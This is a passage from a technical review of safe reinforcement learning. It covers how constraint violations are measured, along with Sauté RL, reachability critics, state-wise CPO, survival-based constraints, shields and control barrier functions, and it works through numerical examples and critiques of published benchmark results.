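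The paper's third measure, violation magnitude, helps to explain this result. It is defined as the average excess over violating episodes only, but the published numbers don't fit that definition. For TRPO-Lagrangian in Car Button, for example, 74% of episodes exceeded the budget and the magnitude was 21.9. Even if every other episode used the full budget of 25, the average cost could be at most about 42, but the published average is 44.8. The numbers do fit if the magnitude is an average over all episodes. If so, dividing it by the violation rate gives the typical excess of a violating episode. In Car Circle, this was about 15 unsafe steps with ADRC and 34 with PID, although the PID version exceeded the budget less often.

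*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "violation rate" for what the previous sections called the any-violation rate, measured over 100 test episodes. In its tasks, several agents have to reach targets or move in formation without hitting obstacles or one another, so a single collision makes the whole episode a violation.

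For any non-negative budget, the share of episodes over budget cannot exceed the share with any violation. The two are equal when the budget is zero but can otherwise differ widely. Policy A, for example, scores 0% by the first definition and 100% by the second. Similarly, the 12.2% on Swimmer doesn't mean the other 87.8% of episodes were free of violations.

For their performance plots, Wang and colleagues use a score that combines the task cost and the safety penalty. In the particle tasks, the task cost at each step is an agent's distance from its target, and overlapping an obstacle adds a penalty of 10. One step of overlap lowers the score as much as staying one unit further from the target for ten steps. An algorithm could improve this score by making faster progress with a few collisions, so a separate violation rate is needed.

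### Extremes and distributions

The developers of OmniSafe tried to look beyond the mean by plotting all the episode costs from training. OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes the plots in two ways. "Extremes" are the largest constraint violations, and "distributions" describe how often the cost stays below the limit, which is the reverse of the share of episodes over budget. The study trained four algorithms on four tasks for 10 million steps with five seeds:

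- PPOLag, which is PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian multiplier, kept seeking higher rewards but had larger extremes and more of its costs above the limit.
- CPPOPID, which adjusts the multiplier by PID control, had markedly smaller extremes.
- CUP, which updates the policy in two stages and uses a projection to enforce the constraint, kept the distribution of costs below the limit.
- PPOSaute, the PPO version of the almost-sure method Sauté, had smaller extremes and a safer distribution.

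A second comparison found a similar trade-off among methods for expected cost. PPOLag and CPO favored high rewards, but their costs fluctuated widely. P3O, a penalty-based version of PPO, earned slightly less reward than PPOLag but exceeded the cost limit less often. PCPO, a variant of CPO that uses projection, differed from CPO in much the same way.

An almost-sure method does well when the whole distribution is visible, which is encouraging. However, OmniSafe gives these results only as plots and descriptions, without numerical values for the extremes, and the results cover training rather than the final policies. The plots also omit every data point more than three standard deviations from the mean, a serious flaw in a study of extremes.

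Policy B has 400 unsafe steps in 5% of its episodes and none in the rest, so its cost averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 87. A cut-off three standard deviations above the average is 20 + 3 × 87 = 281. If the filter used only policy B's episodes, it would remove every bad one, and the plot would show a policy that never enters a hazard. The filter in the study covers a whole training run with a wider spread of costs, so it may have a smaller effect, but it still removes the largest violations first.

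### Measuring the longest run of unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, look inside the episode instead. They argue that a long stay in an unsafe area is more harmful than a few brief visits, even when the total cost is the same. Brief visits near the boundary are also more useful for learning where it lies. Their metric is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

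EMCC = E[ max over episodes τ in a rollout of (longest unsafe run in τ) / (length of τ) ]

A rollout is the episodes that the algorithm collects before it updates the policy. For one 1,000-step episode with 25 unsafe steps, the ratio is 0.025 if those steps are consecutive and 0.001 if no two are adjacent. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, so that later safe behavior cannot hide a dangerous start. They also average only the worst rollouts in each third, such as the worst 10%.

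Circle2D is an environment for testing algorithms quickly. The reward increases towards the center of a forbidden circle. The agent starts to the right of the circle, and the best legal position is in a corridor that leads into it from the left. Each step inside the forbidden region adds 1 to the cost, episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost budget is 5. At level 0 the region is solid, and bumping into it adds to the cost. At level 1 the agent can cross it, and levels 2 and 3 add dead ends where an agent can get stuck with a mediocre reward.

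Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms with three seeds each. Three are versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience. SAC-Lag uses a Lagrangian multiplier, SAC-LB uses a smoothed barrier penalty, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. On level 3 the results were:

| Algorithm | Average cost after training | Cost rate | EMCC in the last third |
|---|---|---|---|
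| SAC-LB | 0 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| SAC-Lag | 6.29 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| CPO | 8.28 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| TRPO-Lag | 9.00 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In this table, ranking the algorithms by EMCC exactly reverses their order by average cost. This is partly because average cost is measured on the finished policy and EMCC during training. SAC-LB finished with no violations, but its EMCC of 0.56 corresponds to staying in the forbidden region for 28 of 50 steps. CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, which also covers training, but WCSAC's EMCC is two and a half times CPO's.

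However, TRPO-Lag achieves the best EMCC with an unsafe policy that drives straight through the forbidden region towards the center. This takes 9 steps, and 9/50 = 0.18, almost exactly its EMCC. The policy exceeds the budget of 5 and had stopped exploring, so its EMCC is low only because the shortcut is short. Eckel and colleagues recognize this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, stable EMCC with a constant cost above the limit indicates that the algorithm has settled on an unsafe policy.

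The definition also penalizes algorithms that collect more episodes per rollout, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. In the Circle2D experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lag collected ten episodes per rollout and the SAC methods only one, so the maximum is taken over ten episodes instead of one. Suppose every algorithm spends half of the episode in the forbidden region in 1% of episodes and is otherwise safe. If EMCC averages the worst 10% of rollouts, it is 0.05 with one episode per rollout and about 0.48 with ten. CPO had a lower EMCC than WCSAC despite collecting more episodes per rollout, so that comparison is sound. Comparisons in which a SAC method appears safer than CPO or TRPO-Lag are much less reliable.

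Eckel and colleagues also ran the algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the usual budget of 25. In Point Circle, SAC-Lag was unsafe more often than WCSAC, but in shorter stretches. Its cost rate was nearly twice as high (0.33 against 0.18), but its EMCC in the last third of training was much lower (0.21 against 0.64). Both methods collect one episode at a time, so rollout size cannot explain the difference. SAC-Lag was still far from safe, since its final policies averaged 182 unsafe steps per episode. Only CPO met the budget on this task, with an average cost of 13.

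In Hopper Velocity, episodes can end early, which distorts the average cost per episode. An agent that falls after 30 steps cannot have a cost above 30. Early in training, TRPO-Lag had a lower average cost than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at this stage. Dividing by episode length is a sensible correction, but TRPO-Lag again had ten episodes per rollout, which could explain a gap of this size.

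None of the five algorithms trains on the length of an unsafe run. Eckel and colleagues propose an objective based on EMCC as future work.

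## Learning methods for almost-sure and state-wise constraints

An ordinary critic learns quantities that are sums over steps. The longest unsafe run in an episode, its worst moment, and whether it runs out of budget are not such sums. Methods for stricter constraints either enlarge the state so that the constraint becomes a sum again, or keep the state and change the critic's recursion.

### Sauté RL puts the budget in the state

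Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enlarge the state to enforce an almost-sure budget. They add the unspent budget, written z, to what the agent observes. It starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. They then change the reward:

r̃_t = r_t if z_t ≥ 0, and −n if z_t < 0

where n is a large penalty. No separate constraint remains, so any standard algorithm can maximize r̃.

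Suppose a robot has a budget of 2 for a five-step episode, earns a reward of 1 for each step of driving, and faces a penalty of n = 10. It drives straight through a hazard:

| Step | Cost | Budget left before the step | Original reward | Sauté reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 |

The original rewards add up to 5 and the Sauté rewards to −6. If the robot can leave the hazard after step 2 and wait outside during step 3, it earns nothing on that step but finishes with a total of 4, so it learns to wait. A robot that had reached step 3 with enough budget left would learn to keep driving. The two robots may have the same position and speed and differ only in z.

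Costs are never negative, so a robot that exceeds its budget stays over it and is penalized on every later step. Early overspending is therefore penalized much more than late overspending. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot receives 989 penalties if it overspends at step 10 but nine if it overspends at step 990. If it overspends on the last step, the formula applies no penalty, so software for finite episodes should check the budget after each step instead of before it.

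### What a finite penalty guarantees

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty n is infinite and the best policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget almost surely and is the best policy that does. The theorem thus assumes that some policy can always stay within the budget. For finite n, they show that the enlarged problem obeys the usual Bellman equation, so ordinary critics work, and that its optimal value approaches the infinite-penalty value as n grows. These results require bounded task costs, a compact action set and transition probabilities that vary continuously.

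None of this gives the failure rate at a particular n, but a short calculation bounds it. The paper minimizes a task cost instead of maximizing a reward. Let that cost lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let σ be the first step with a negative budget. From then on the policy pays n per step, which is worth nγ^σ/(1 − γ) at the start of the episode. A policy that never overspends pays at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. The optimal policy cannot pay more than that, so E[γ^σ] ≤ 1/n, and therefore

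P(the budget is overspent by step T) ≤ 1 / (n γ^T)

At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 200 limits the failure rate to 1.4% over the first 100 steps but gives no guarantee over 1,000. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% over 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 230,000, because discounting weakens the penalty for late violations. The optimal policy may do much better than this bound.

Very large penalties work poorly in training. Sootla and colleagues used a penalty of n = 200 in their double-pendulum experiments. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again, though the differences were small. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, because these penalties are far larger than the task costs, which are at most 1.

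### How Sauté performed

In the first test, a pendulum has to swing upright, and a budget of 30 limits how long it can spend near an unsafe angle. Sootla and colleagues applied Sauté to PPO, TRPO and SAC, with five seeds and 100 test episodes. None of the three exceeded the budget in any episode, while CPO and all the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some. The paper calls this safety with probability one, but 100 test episodes can't establish that.

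Average cost can mislead even when the physics is deterministic, as in a double pendulum task. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO learned to pursue the task when the pendulum started in some positions and to stay safe when it started in others. Their average cost met the limit of 40, but cost varied widely between episodes, and some episodes resembled those of an unconstrained agent. Sauté TRPO did best overall.

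The results in Safety Gym were less clear-cut. Point and Car robots had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region, with a cost budget of 20. A few Sauté episodes still exceeded the budget. Most Sauté episodes matched the returns of Lagrangian TRPO, but in a few the robot gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered the average return. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO had higher average returns but regularly exceeded the budget.

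That comparison disadvantages the expected-cost methods because Sootla and colleagues set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. An agent that ignored safety would already have met the expected-cost constraint, so there was little to push a Lagrangian multiplier up. The experiment shows that many episodes can exceed the budget even when the average meets it, but it doesn't show how many would do so if the Lagrangian method had a tighter limit.

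The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Without the penalty, the double-pendulum agent behaved like unconstrained TRPO. Without z, the remaining budget, in its observations, the agent was safe but did the task much worse, apparently because it cautiously left part of the budget unused. Removing z did little harm on the single pendulum. Those episodes all started from nearly the same position, so the budget left at each step was similar across episodes and the agent didn't need to observe it.

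Since the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can work with several budgets. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only at 60. A benchmark could therefore score a single Sauté policy at several limits, while an ordinary Lagrangian policy needs new training for each one. The published code divides each cost by the budget d, so a budget of zero needs a small change to the code. Without the division, z starts at 0 and the first unsafe step makes it negative.

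Sauté does not prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), addresses this with Simmer, which keeps Sauté's extra state but starts training with a strict budget and relaxes it towards the target. The researchers had noticed that lower budgets led to smaller bursts of cost. One version of Simmer adjusts the budget with a proportional-integral controller. For example, if the scheduled budget is 10 and the worst episode in the batch has a cost of 14, the error is −4, and with a gain of 0.5 the proportional term lowers the next budget by 2. A second version learns by trial and error whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. Both versions assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule. Sootla and colleagues report that Simmer can improve safety during training under both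 expected and almost-sure budgets.

They also argue that expected-cost methods often need the extra state. In their example, two routes through a hazard cross, and a robot at the crossing has to know how much cost it has already incurred. This is true for an almost-sure budget. But when the limit applies to average cost, and reward and cost share a discount factor, the extra state cannot raise the best achievable return, though it may make training easier.

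### Reachability methods look for the worst future state

Sauté lets an agent choose when to be unsafe, as long as its total cost stays within the budget. Reachability methods aim to rule out unsafe steps altogether. They come from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a control theory technique for computing the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) calls this analysis one of the most widely used approaches to hard constraints in reinforcement learning.

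The methods need a way to learn the condition "safe at every future step", which an ordinary critic cannot learn directly, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out. Building on work by Fisac and co-authors, among others, they use a value function for the worst violation ahead. Let g(s) be the signed margin from the section on cost signals with its sign reversed, so that g is positive inside a hazard and negative outside. For a policy π,

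V(s) = max over all future steps t of g(s_t)

The worst violation from here on is either the current one or the worst one from the next state s′ on, which gives the recursion

V(s) = max{ g(s), V(s′) }

For the safest possible policy it becomes

V*(s) = max{ g(s), min over a of V*(s′) }

These three five-step drives past a hazard show how the maximum differs from the sum:

| Drive | g at steps 0 to 4 (m) | Total cost | Worst g (m) |
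|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −0.5, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −0.5 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Deep, one step | −0.5, −0.5, 0.25, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Near miss | −0.5, −0.2, −0.01, −0.2, −0.5 | 0 | −0.01 |

The drive along the edge exceeds a budget of 2, but the deep one does not. Both violate the reachability constraint V ≤ 0, the deep one by more. For the deep drive, V is calculated backwards from the last step. It is −0.5 at steps 4 and 3 and 0.25 at steps 2, 1 and 0, so its value at the start of the episode reflects the full size of the violation. V is −0.5 after the violation because the maximum covers only the future, so the agent does not need to remember past costs.

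According to *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if V ≤ 0 for a policy in the current state, the policy is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint from then on. If V* ≤ 0, at least one such policy exists. The guarantee holds for the exact value function in a deterministic environment, but a neural network only approximates that function.

Discounting introduces another error. Without it, the recursion has too many solutions. If a robot is circling safely with g = −0.5, for instance, then V = 3 at every point of the circle also satisfies the equation. A common remedy is

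V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max{ g(s), min over a of V(s′) }

which has a unique solution when γ is below 1. But this solution is never higher than the true worst violation, and it can be too low in exactly the states that matter. Suppose g is −1 until an unavoidable violation of 0.25. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value is positive only during the last 22 steps before the violation. Any earlier, the robot is doomed but the critic classifies its state as safe. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

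The maximum also can't be merged with the reward as an expected sum can, so the agent needs separate critics for the two. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an approach in which the agent learns to pursue reward without leaving the feasible set, the states from which it can remain safe. Outside that set, it tries to limit the constraint violation. A reachability method therefore still has an objective when a random layout starts the robot in an infeasible state, where a plain hard constraint has no solution.

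The survey identifies finding the largest feasible set as the main difficulty. A poor policy stays safe from few states, so a critic that evaluates only the current policy rules out states from which a better policy could stay safe.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers reachability functions better suited than value functions based on summed costs to continuous measurements, such as the distance to an obstacle. Value functions based on summed costs usually receive a binary signal, like the cost in the benchmarks.

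### When chance is involved

Averaging becomes a problem again when outcomes are random. Suppose half of all episodes from some state never come closer than 0.5 meters to a hazard, and the other half reach 0.3 meters inside one. The average of the worst g is (−0.5 + 0.3)/2 = −0.1. A critic that learns this average classifies the state as safe, although half of the episodes violate the constraint.

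*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduces a method called RESPO, extends reachability to random environments. It measures violations with a loss that is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, so a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one. The price is that the loss, like the binary cost, gives no warning near the boundary. RESPO also defines a reachability estimation function φ(s) between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the policy will reach a violation from s. This has a simple recursion:

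φ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the average of φ(s′)

In the example above, φ is 0.5. At the start of an episode, φ equals the any-violation rate from the previous section, so a Safety-Gymnasium task provides everything needed to estimate it. A state is feasible for the policy if φ is 0. A trained network will rarely output exactly 0, so in practice an algorithm has to accept some small value, and any positive tolerance turns the almost-sure constraint into a chance constraint.

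### State-wise CPO still limits an expectation

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), which Zhao and co-authors published in 2023, limits the worst single-step cost of an episode but keeps the machinery of CPO. It adds the highest cost so far, M_t, to the state. The new cost signal is the amount by which each step exceeds that record:

D_t = max(0, c_t − M_t)

If the costs of five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the record goes up by 0.2 at the second step and by 0.3 at the fourth. The increments add up to 0.5, which is the maximum. The maximum has become a sum, and a CPO-style update can limit its expected value:

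E[ max over t of c_t ] ≤ w

The constraint still bounds an expectation, although its name suggests a limit in every state. With w = 0.05, a policy may reach a cost of 0.05 in every episode, or a cost of 1 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Only w = 0 rules out violations almost surely.

With the benchmarks' binary costs, the maximum cost in an episode is 1 if any step is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the any-violation rate. SCPO with w = 0.05 therefore imposes a 5% chance constraint on these tasks.

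The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists SCPO among methods that limit the expected cost at each step. A limit on the expected maximum cost is stronger, for the same reason that a joint chance constraint is stronger than a separate limit on each step. According to the survey, SCPO guarantees safety after training has converged but not during training.

### Which methods the shared libraries include

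Most researchers compare a new method with whatever the shared libraries contain. The survey's table of representative algorithms records which ones were available in 2024 in OmniSafe, SafePO and FSRL, another library of safe reinforcement learning methods. Counted by formulation, the entries are:

| Constraint | Methods in the table | OmniSafe | SafePO | FSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 23 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
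| Expected visits to unsafe states | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint chance constraint | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost at each step | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is a selection, and OmniSafe's own list also includes early-termination methods, which the survey does not cover. Even so, a researcher who used only these libraries could compare a new algorithm with up to 12 expected-cost methods, plus Sauté and Simmer, but would find no method for per-step constraints.

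OmniSafe and SafePO include both of the almost-sure cumulative methods but fewer than half of the expected-cost ones, so strictness alone does not explain the gap. Sauté is easy to include because it wraps the environment and leaves the algorithm almost unchanged. Many methods for per-step constraints need more than the standard interface offers. Sootla and colleagues note that methods based on control theory make strong prior assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the system or a safe policy to start from. Six of the ten methods in the bottom row have public code from their authors, but someone would have to supply those inputs for every benchmark task.

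The gap therefore has a technical cause. But if comparisons rarely include per-step methods, published rankings provide little evidence of how those methods would perform, and newcomers have less reason to develop them.

### A per-step method on a budget benchmark

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows what happens when researchers bring a method based on per-step signals to these tasks anyway. At each step, the method calculates a continuation probability from the cost c,

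α = exp(−λc)

and multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by α. The constant λ sets the severity and is not a Lagrange multiplier here. At λ = 0.9, the final value in the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, an unsafe step reduces the value of the current reward and all later ones to 41%. After 25 unsafe steps, less than a billionth is left. An agent that takes its permitted 25 unsafe steps early on thus has almost nothing to gain from the rest of the episode.

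The underlying constraint is a lower limit on the probability of surviving until a random time, where the process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. If G is the total cost by then, that probability is

S = E[ exp(−λG) ]

whereas the ordinary discounted cost is E[G]. One does not determine the other. If G is 0 in 90% of runs and 20 in the rest, S is about 0.9 and the expected cost is 2. Changing the 20 to 200 leaves S at about 0.9 and raises the expected cost to 20. The paper gives a formal version of this argument, in which the expected cost grows without limit while S stays fixed.

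The two measures agree if G follows an exponential distribution with mean τ. The expected cost is then τ and S equals 1/(1 + λτ), so a limit on one converts exactly into a limit on the other. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* therefore uses Safety-Gymnasium to check where a survival constraint can replace a budget. For each task, it fits an exponential curve to the costs of an unconstrained agent. The curve must match the shape of the costs, and its height at zero, the prefactor, must be close to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

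Car Button has the right shape but the wrong height. Its prefactor is only 20.8, which suggests that most runs have no violation by the random stopping time while a minority have many. The fitted τ is 37.7, over three times the actual discounted cost of 10.6. The table compares the prefactors with the results after one million training steps, for the two versions of the method, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, and for CPO:

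| Task | Prefactor | AS-SAC return (cost) | VT-MPO return (cost) | CPO return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 76.9 | 2,779 (0.4) | 829 (1.3) | 1,522 (20.0) |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 80.8 | 2,608 (0.2) | 2,021 (1.6) | 1,163 (18.2) |
| Racecar Circle | 0.5 | 26.6 (22.6) | 1.0 (7.3) | 1.6 (21.5) |
| Point Goal | 3.8 | 25.6 (57.6) | 15.6 (59.6) | 8.2 (32.8) |
| Car Button | 20.8 | 0.1 (311) | 15.5 (303) | −0.8 (41.0) |

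On Car Button, both versions had costs about 12 times the limit of 25. An unconstrained agent trained with MPO, the algorithm behind VT-MPO, had a lower cost of 250. Every other method in the comparison also missed the limit, so the budget may not explain these results. Car Button is hard under either kind of constraint. The best SafePO result after ten million steps had a return of only 0.1. With three million steps, AS-SAC reduced its cost to 4.0, but its return was −1.6.

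The two velocity tasks gave the opposite result. AS-SAC earned the highest return of any method that stayed within the limit, while using less than half a step of its 25-step allowance. A method that doesn't plan around a cost budget can evidently rank first on a benchmark that sets one, at least where acting safely reduces reward only slightly. The short training run helped AS-SAC, which reuses old experience, while CPO doesn't. The best SafePO results after ten million steps were higher, at about 3,300 on both tasks.

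The prefactor predicts success poorly. Racecar Circle has the worst mismatch of the five tasks in the table, yet AS-SAC had the best return within the limit there too. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* acknowledges that a mismatch means only that survival is not a justified substitute for cumulative cost, not that the method will fail. It also gives no clear cut-off between a match and a mismatch. Hopper, with a prefactor of 62.5, is a match in its table but a mismatch in its text.

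The method's main application is simulated human walking, with limits on speed, joint torque and the force of each footstep. Exceeding a limit means the gait is getting worse at that moment, and no cumulative budget permits it. The paper argues that such budgets are better suited to fuel or total exposure. It offers no hard guarantee in either setting, and recommends adding other mechanisms, such as shields, or using them instead, where unsafe actions must never happen.

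### Giving reachability a budget

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, respond to budgets in the opposite way. They regard the restriction of most reachability methods to hard constraints as a shortcoming, and adapt the approach to cumulative cost. Let Q*(s, a) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. With a budget δ, the agent may choose only actions for which

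Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

If three actions have minimum future costs of 0.5, 2 and 4 and the budget is 3, the agent rules out the third and picks whichever of the others has the higher expected reward. This resembles the minimal budget of Castellano and colleagues, but uses an expected cost instead of the worst case. Q* depends only on costs, so the agent can learn it independently of the reward and the current policy. This removes the multiplier λ and the instability of adjusting it.

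In a deterministic environment, δ can be the remaining budget, but this fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 2 and the best available action costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its expected cost is 2, so the rule allows it. If it costs 4, the remaining budget is −2 and the rule forbids every action, even though the policy met its expected-cost limit. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity in random environments, chosen so that some action is always available and the expected cost stays within the original limit.

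Their method learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. They tested it on grid worlds, on a standard offline benchmark and on ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be unacceptable. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods while staying safe.

The result supports having budgets in benchmarks, because a designer whose task has a real budget can now use reachability to manage it. But in random environments the method constrains expected cumulative cost, the same quantity that CPO and the Lagrangian methods target. The shipping example also mixes time in a congested lane, which might reasonably have a budget, with collisions, which should not.

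## Shields and control barrier functions

The methods in the previous section train a policy to be safe. A shield instead lets the policy propose any action and checks it before the robot carries it out. The safety guarantee depends only on this check, so the policy can be any neural network. However, the designer has to know a lot about the robot and its surroundings in advance.

### The states from which safety can be maintained

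Alshiekh and co-authors introduced shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018, for problems with a finite number of states. Their shield needs a safety specification and an abstract model. The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as "never enter cell 7". The model lists the states that can follow each state and action, and it can omit anything irrelevant to safety.

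An algorithm uses these inputs to compute the states in which the agent can still stay safe. It starts with every state that satisfies the specification, then repeatedly removes those in which no action is certain to lead to a state in the set, until there are none left to remove.

For example, a cart moves along a row of cells towards a wall at cell 0. At each step it raises its speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and then moves that many cells. Its state is (distance, speed). In state (1, 2), the cart will hit the wall even if it brakes, because it still moves one cell, so the algorithm removes this state in the first pass. Braking in (3, 3) leads to (1, 2), so the second pass removes (3, 3). In (4, 3), the cart can brake to (2, 2), (1, 1) and finally (1, 0), so this state stays. The shield allows only braking in (4, 3), although keeping the same speed would not cause a collision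 until the following step.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how Alshiekh's shield intervenes. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The method suits only small problems, since the computation needed in advance grows exponentially with the number of states. A robot with 12 position and speed variables, each divided into 10 levels, has a trillion states.

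The guarantee also depends on the model being conformant, meaning it includes every safety-relevant behavior of the real system. The model may also include outcomes that never occur, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary. If it omits an outcome that does occur, the shield may approve an unsafe action.

### What happens to an unsafe action

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers, out of 620 search results, whose methods guarantee safety both during training and afterwards. They group the methods by how they deal with unsafe actions:

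- Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the first is unsafe, the other two get 60% and 40%.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe action, which can be random or come from a failsafe controller.
- Projection swaps it for the nearest safe action.

Replacement and projection complicate learning because the agent proposes one action and the robot carries out another. If the algorithm credits the result to the proposed action, the agent may never learn that it was unsafe. Crediting the executed action is more accurate, but algorithms such as PPO are designed to learn from actions that their own policy chose. A third option is to credit the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the check rejects it.

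Krasowski and colleagues compared all three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Every method was safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, despite being comparatively simple to implement. Adding a penalty for triggering the check improved performance further.

These systems are small enough that the researchers could compute a control invariant set, a set of states that the system can always stay within if it takes the right actions. The experiments therefore confirm that the guarantees hold when their assumptions do. They provide little evidence about a four-legged robot like Doggo, for which nobody has supplied such a set.

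### Probabilistic shields

A shield that blocks every action with any risk may leave the agent nothing to do. Probabilistic shields take the size of the risk into account. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, describe one family, probabilistic logic shields, which multiply the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe:

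π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ P(safe|s, a′) · π(a′|s)

Suppose a car's policy accelerates with probability 80% and brakes with probability 20%, and that accelerating is safe half the time while braking is always safe. The shielded policy accelerates 67% of the time, which reduces the risk of an unsafe step only from 40% to 33%. The shield completely blocks an action only if it has no chance of being safe.

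Probabilistic logic shields also check safety only one or a few steps ahead. Ascari and colleagues extend them to options, which are short routines such as "drive right to the next intersection". A critic learns the probability that the whole routine will be safe, which is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, a ten-step routine with a 99% chance of safety at each step is safe about 90% of the time. The critic learns from experience, without a model of how the environment changes.

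The test environment was a simulated city laid out as a grid. On the larger map, learning the critic during training led to 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that used the same options. Training the critic in advance nearly eliminated violations. Because an episode ends at the first violation, these figures count episodes with a violation rather than unsafe steps. The agent also had help from its designers, who supplied correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and the four options.

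### What ProSh guarantees

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, propose a shield that needs neither a model nor safety rules. ProSh adds a risk budget x to the state, much as Sauté adds the unspent budget, but x limits the expected future cost. A backup critic estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the policy's proposals would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate.

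Ignoring discounting, suppose the proposals have an expected future cost of 8, the safest action has one of 2, and the budget is 5. The shield then takes the safest action with probability

λ = (8 − 5) / (8 − 2) = 0.5

which brings the expected cost down to exactly 5. Half of the time, the robot still carries out the riskier proposal.

The theorem limits the expected discounted cost of a shielded policy to

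x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. This holds during training too, provided that the starting budget is large enough for the safest policy according to the critic. But at γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the limit, and the experiments used budgets of only 5 and 10. A neural network can easily have an error that large somewhere, particularly early in training. The paper also proves that shielding preserves the best achievable return, but only for deterministic environments.

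ProSh thus guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues present this as an advantage over older shields, using an example with a cost limit of 0.5. The best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, so its average cost and average reward are both 0.5. A classic shield would block the higher-cost action, and Sauté would reject it because taking it exceeds the budget. Rejecting that action would be right if the cost represented an injury rather than wear.

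The ProSh experiments covered six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds each. ProSh kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on the two velocity tasks and after a few steps on the two Circle tasks. On the two Goal tasks, it was much safer than CPO and the Lagrangian methods but earned less reward. Sauté was safer still but earned almost no reward. The paper describes the velocity and Circle results as "absolute safety", meaning that the average cost stayed below the limit of 10. A policy could meet that limit while taking several unsafe steps in every episode.

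ProSh shows that a shield can run on these benchmarks without extra information by replacing the hard constraint with the expected-cost constraint used in CPO.

### Control barrier functions

For continuous motion, control theory offers a check that doesn't require listing states. It starts with a function h of the robot's state x, chosen so that the safe set is

h(x) ≥ 0

The signed margin from the section on cost signals is a natural first candidate. To stay in the safe set, the robot must not let h fall below zero, so the method limits how fast h may fall:

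ḣ ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α > 0 sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The condition allows h to decrease quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, but not at all at the boundary, where h = 0. h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every point of the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the condition. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition never leaves the set.

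Many robots have dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. The filter then takes the policy's proposal and finds the nearest allowed action:

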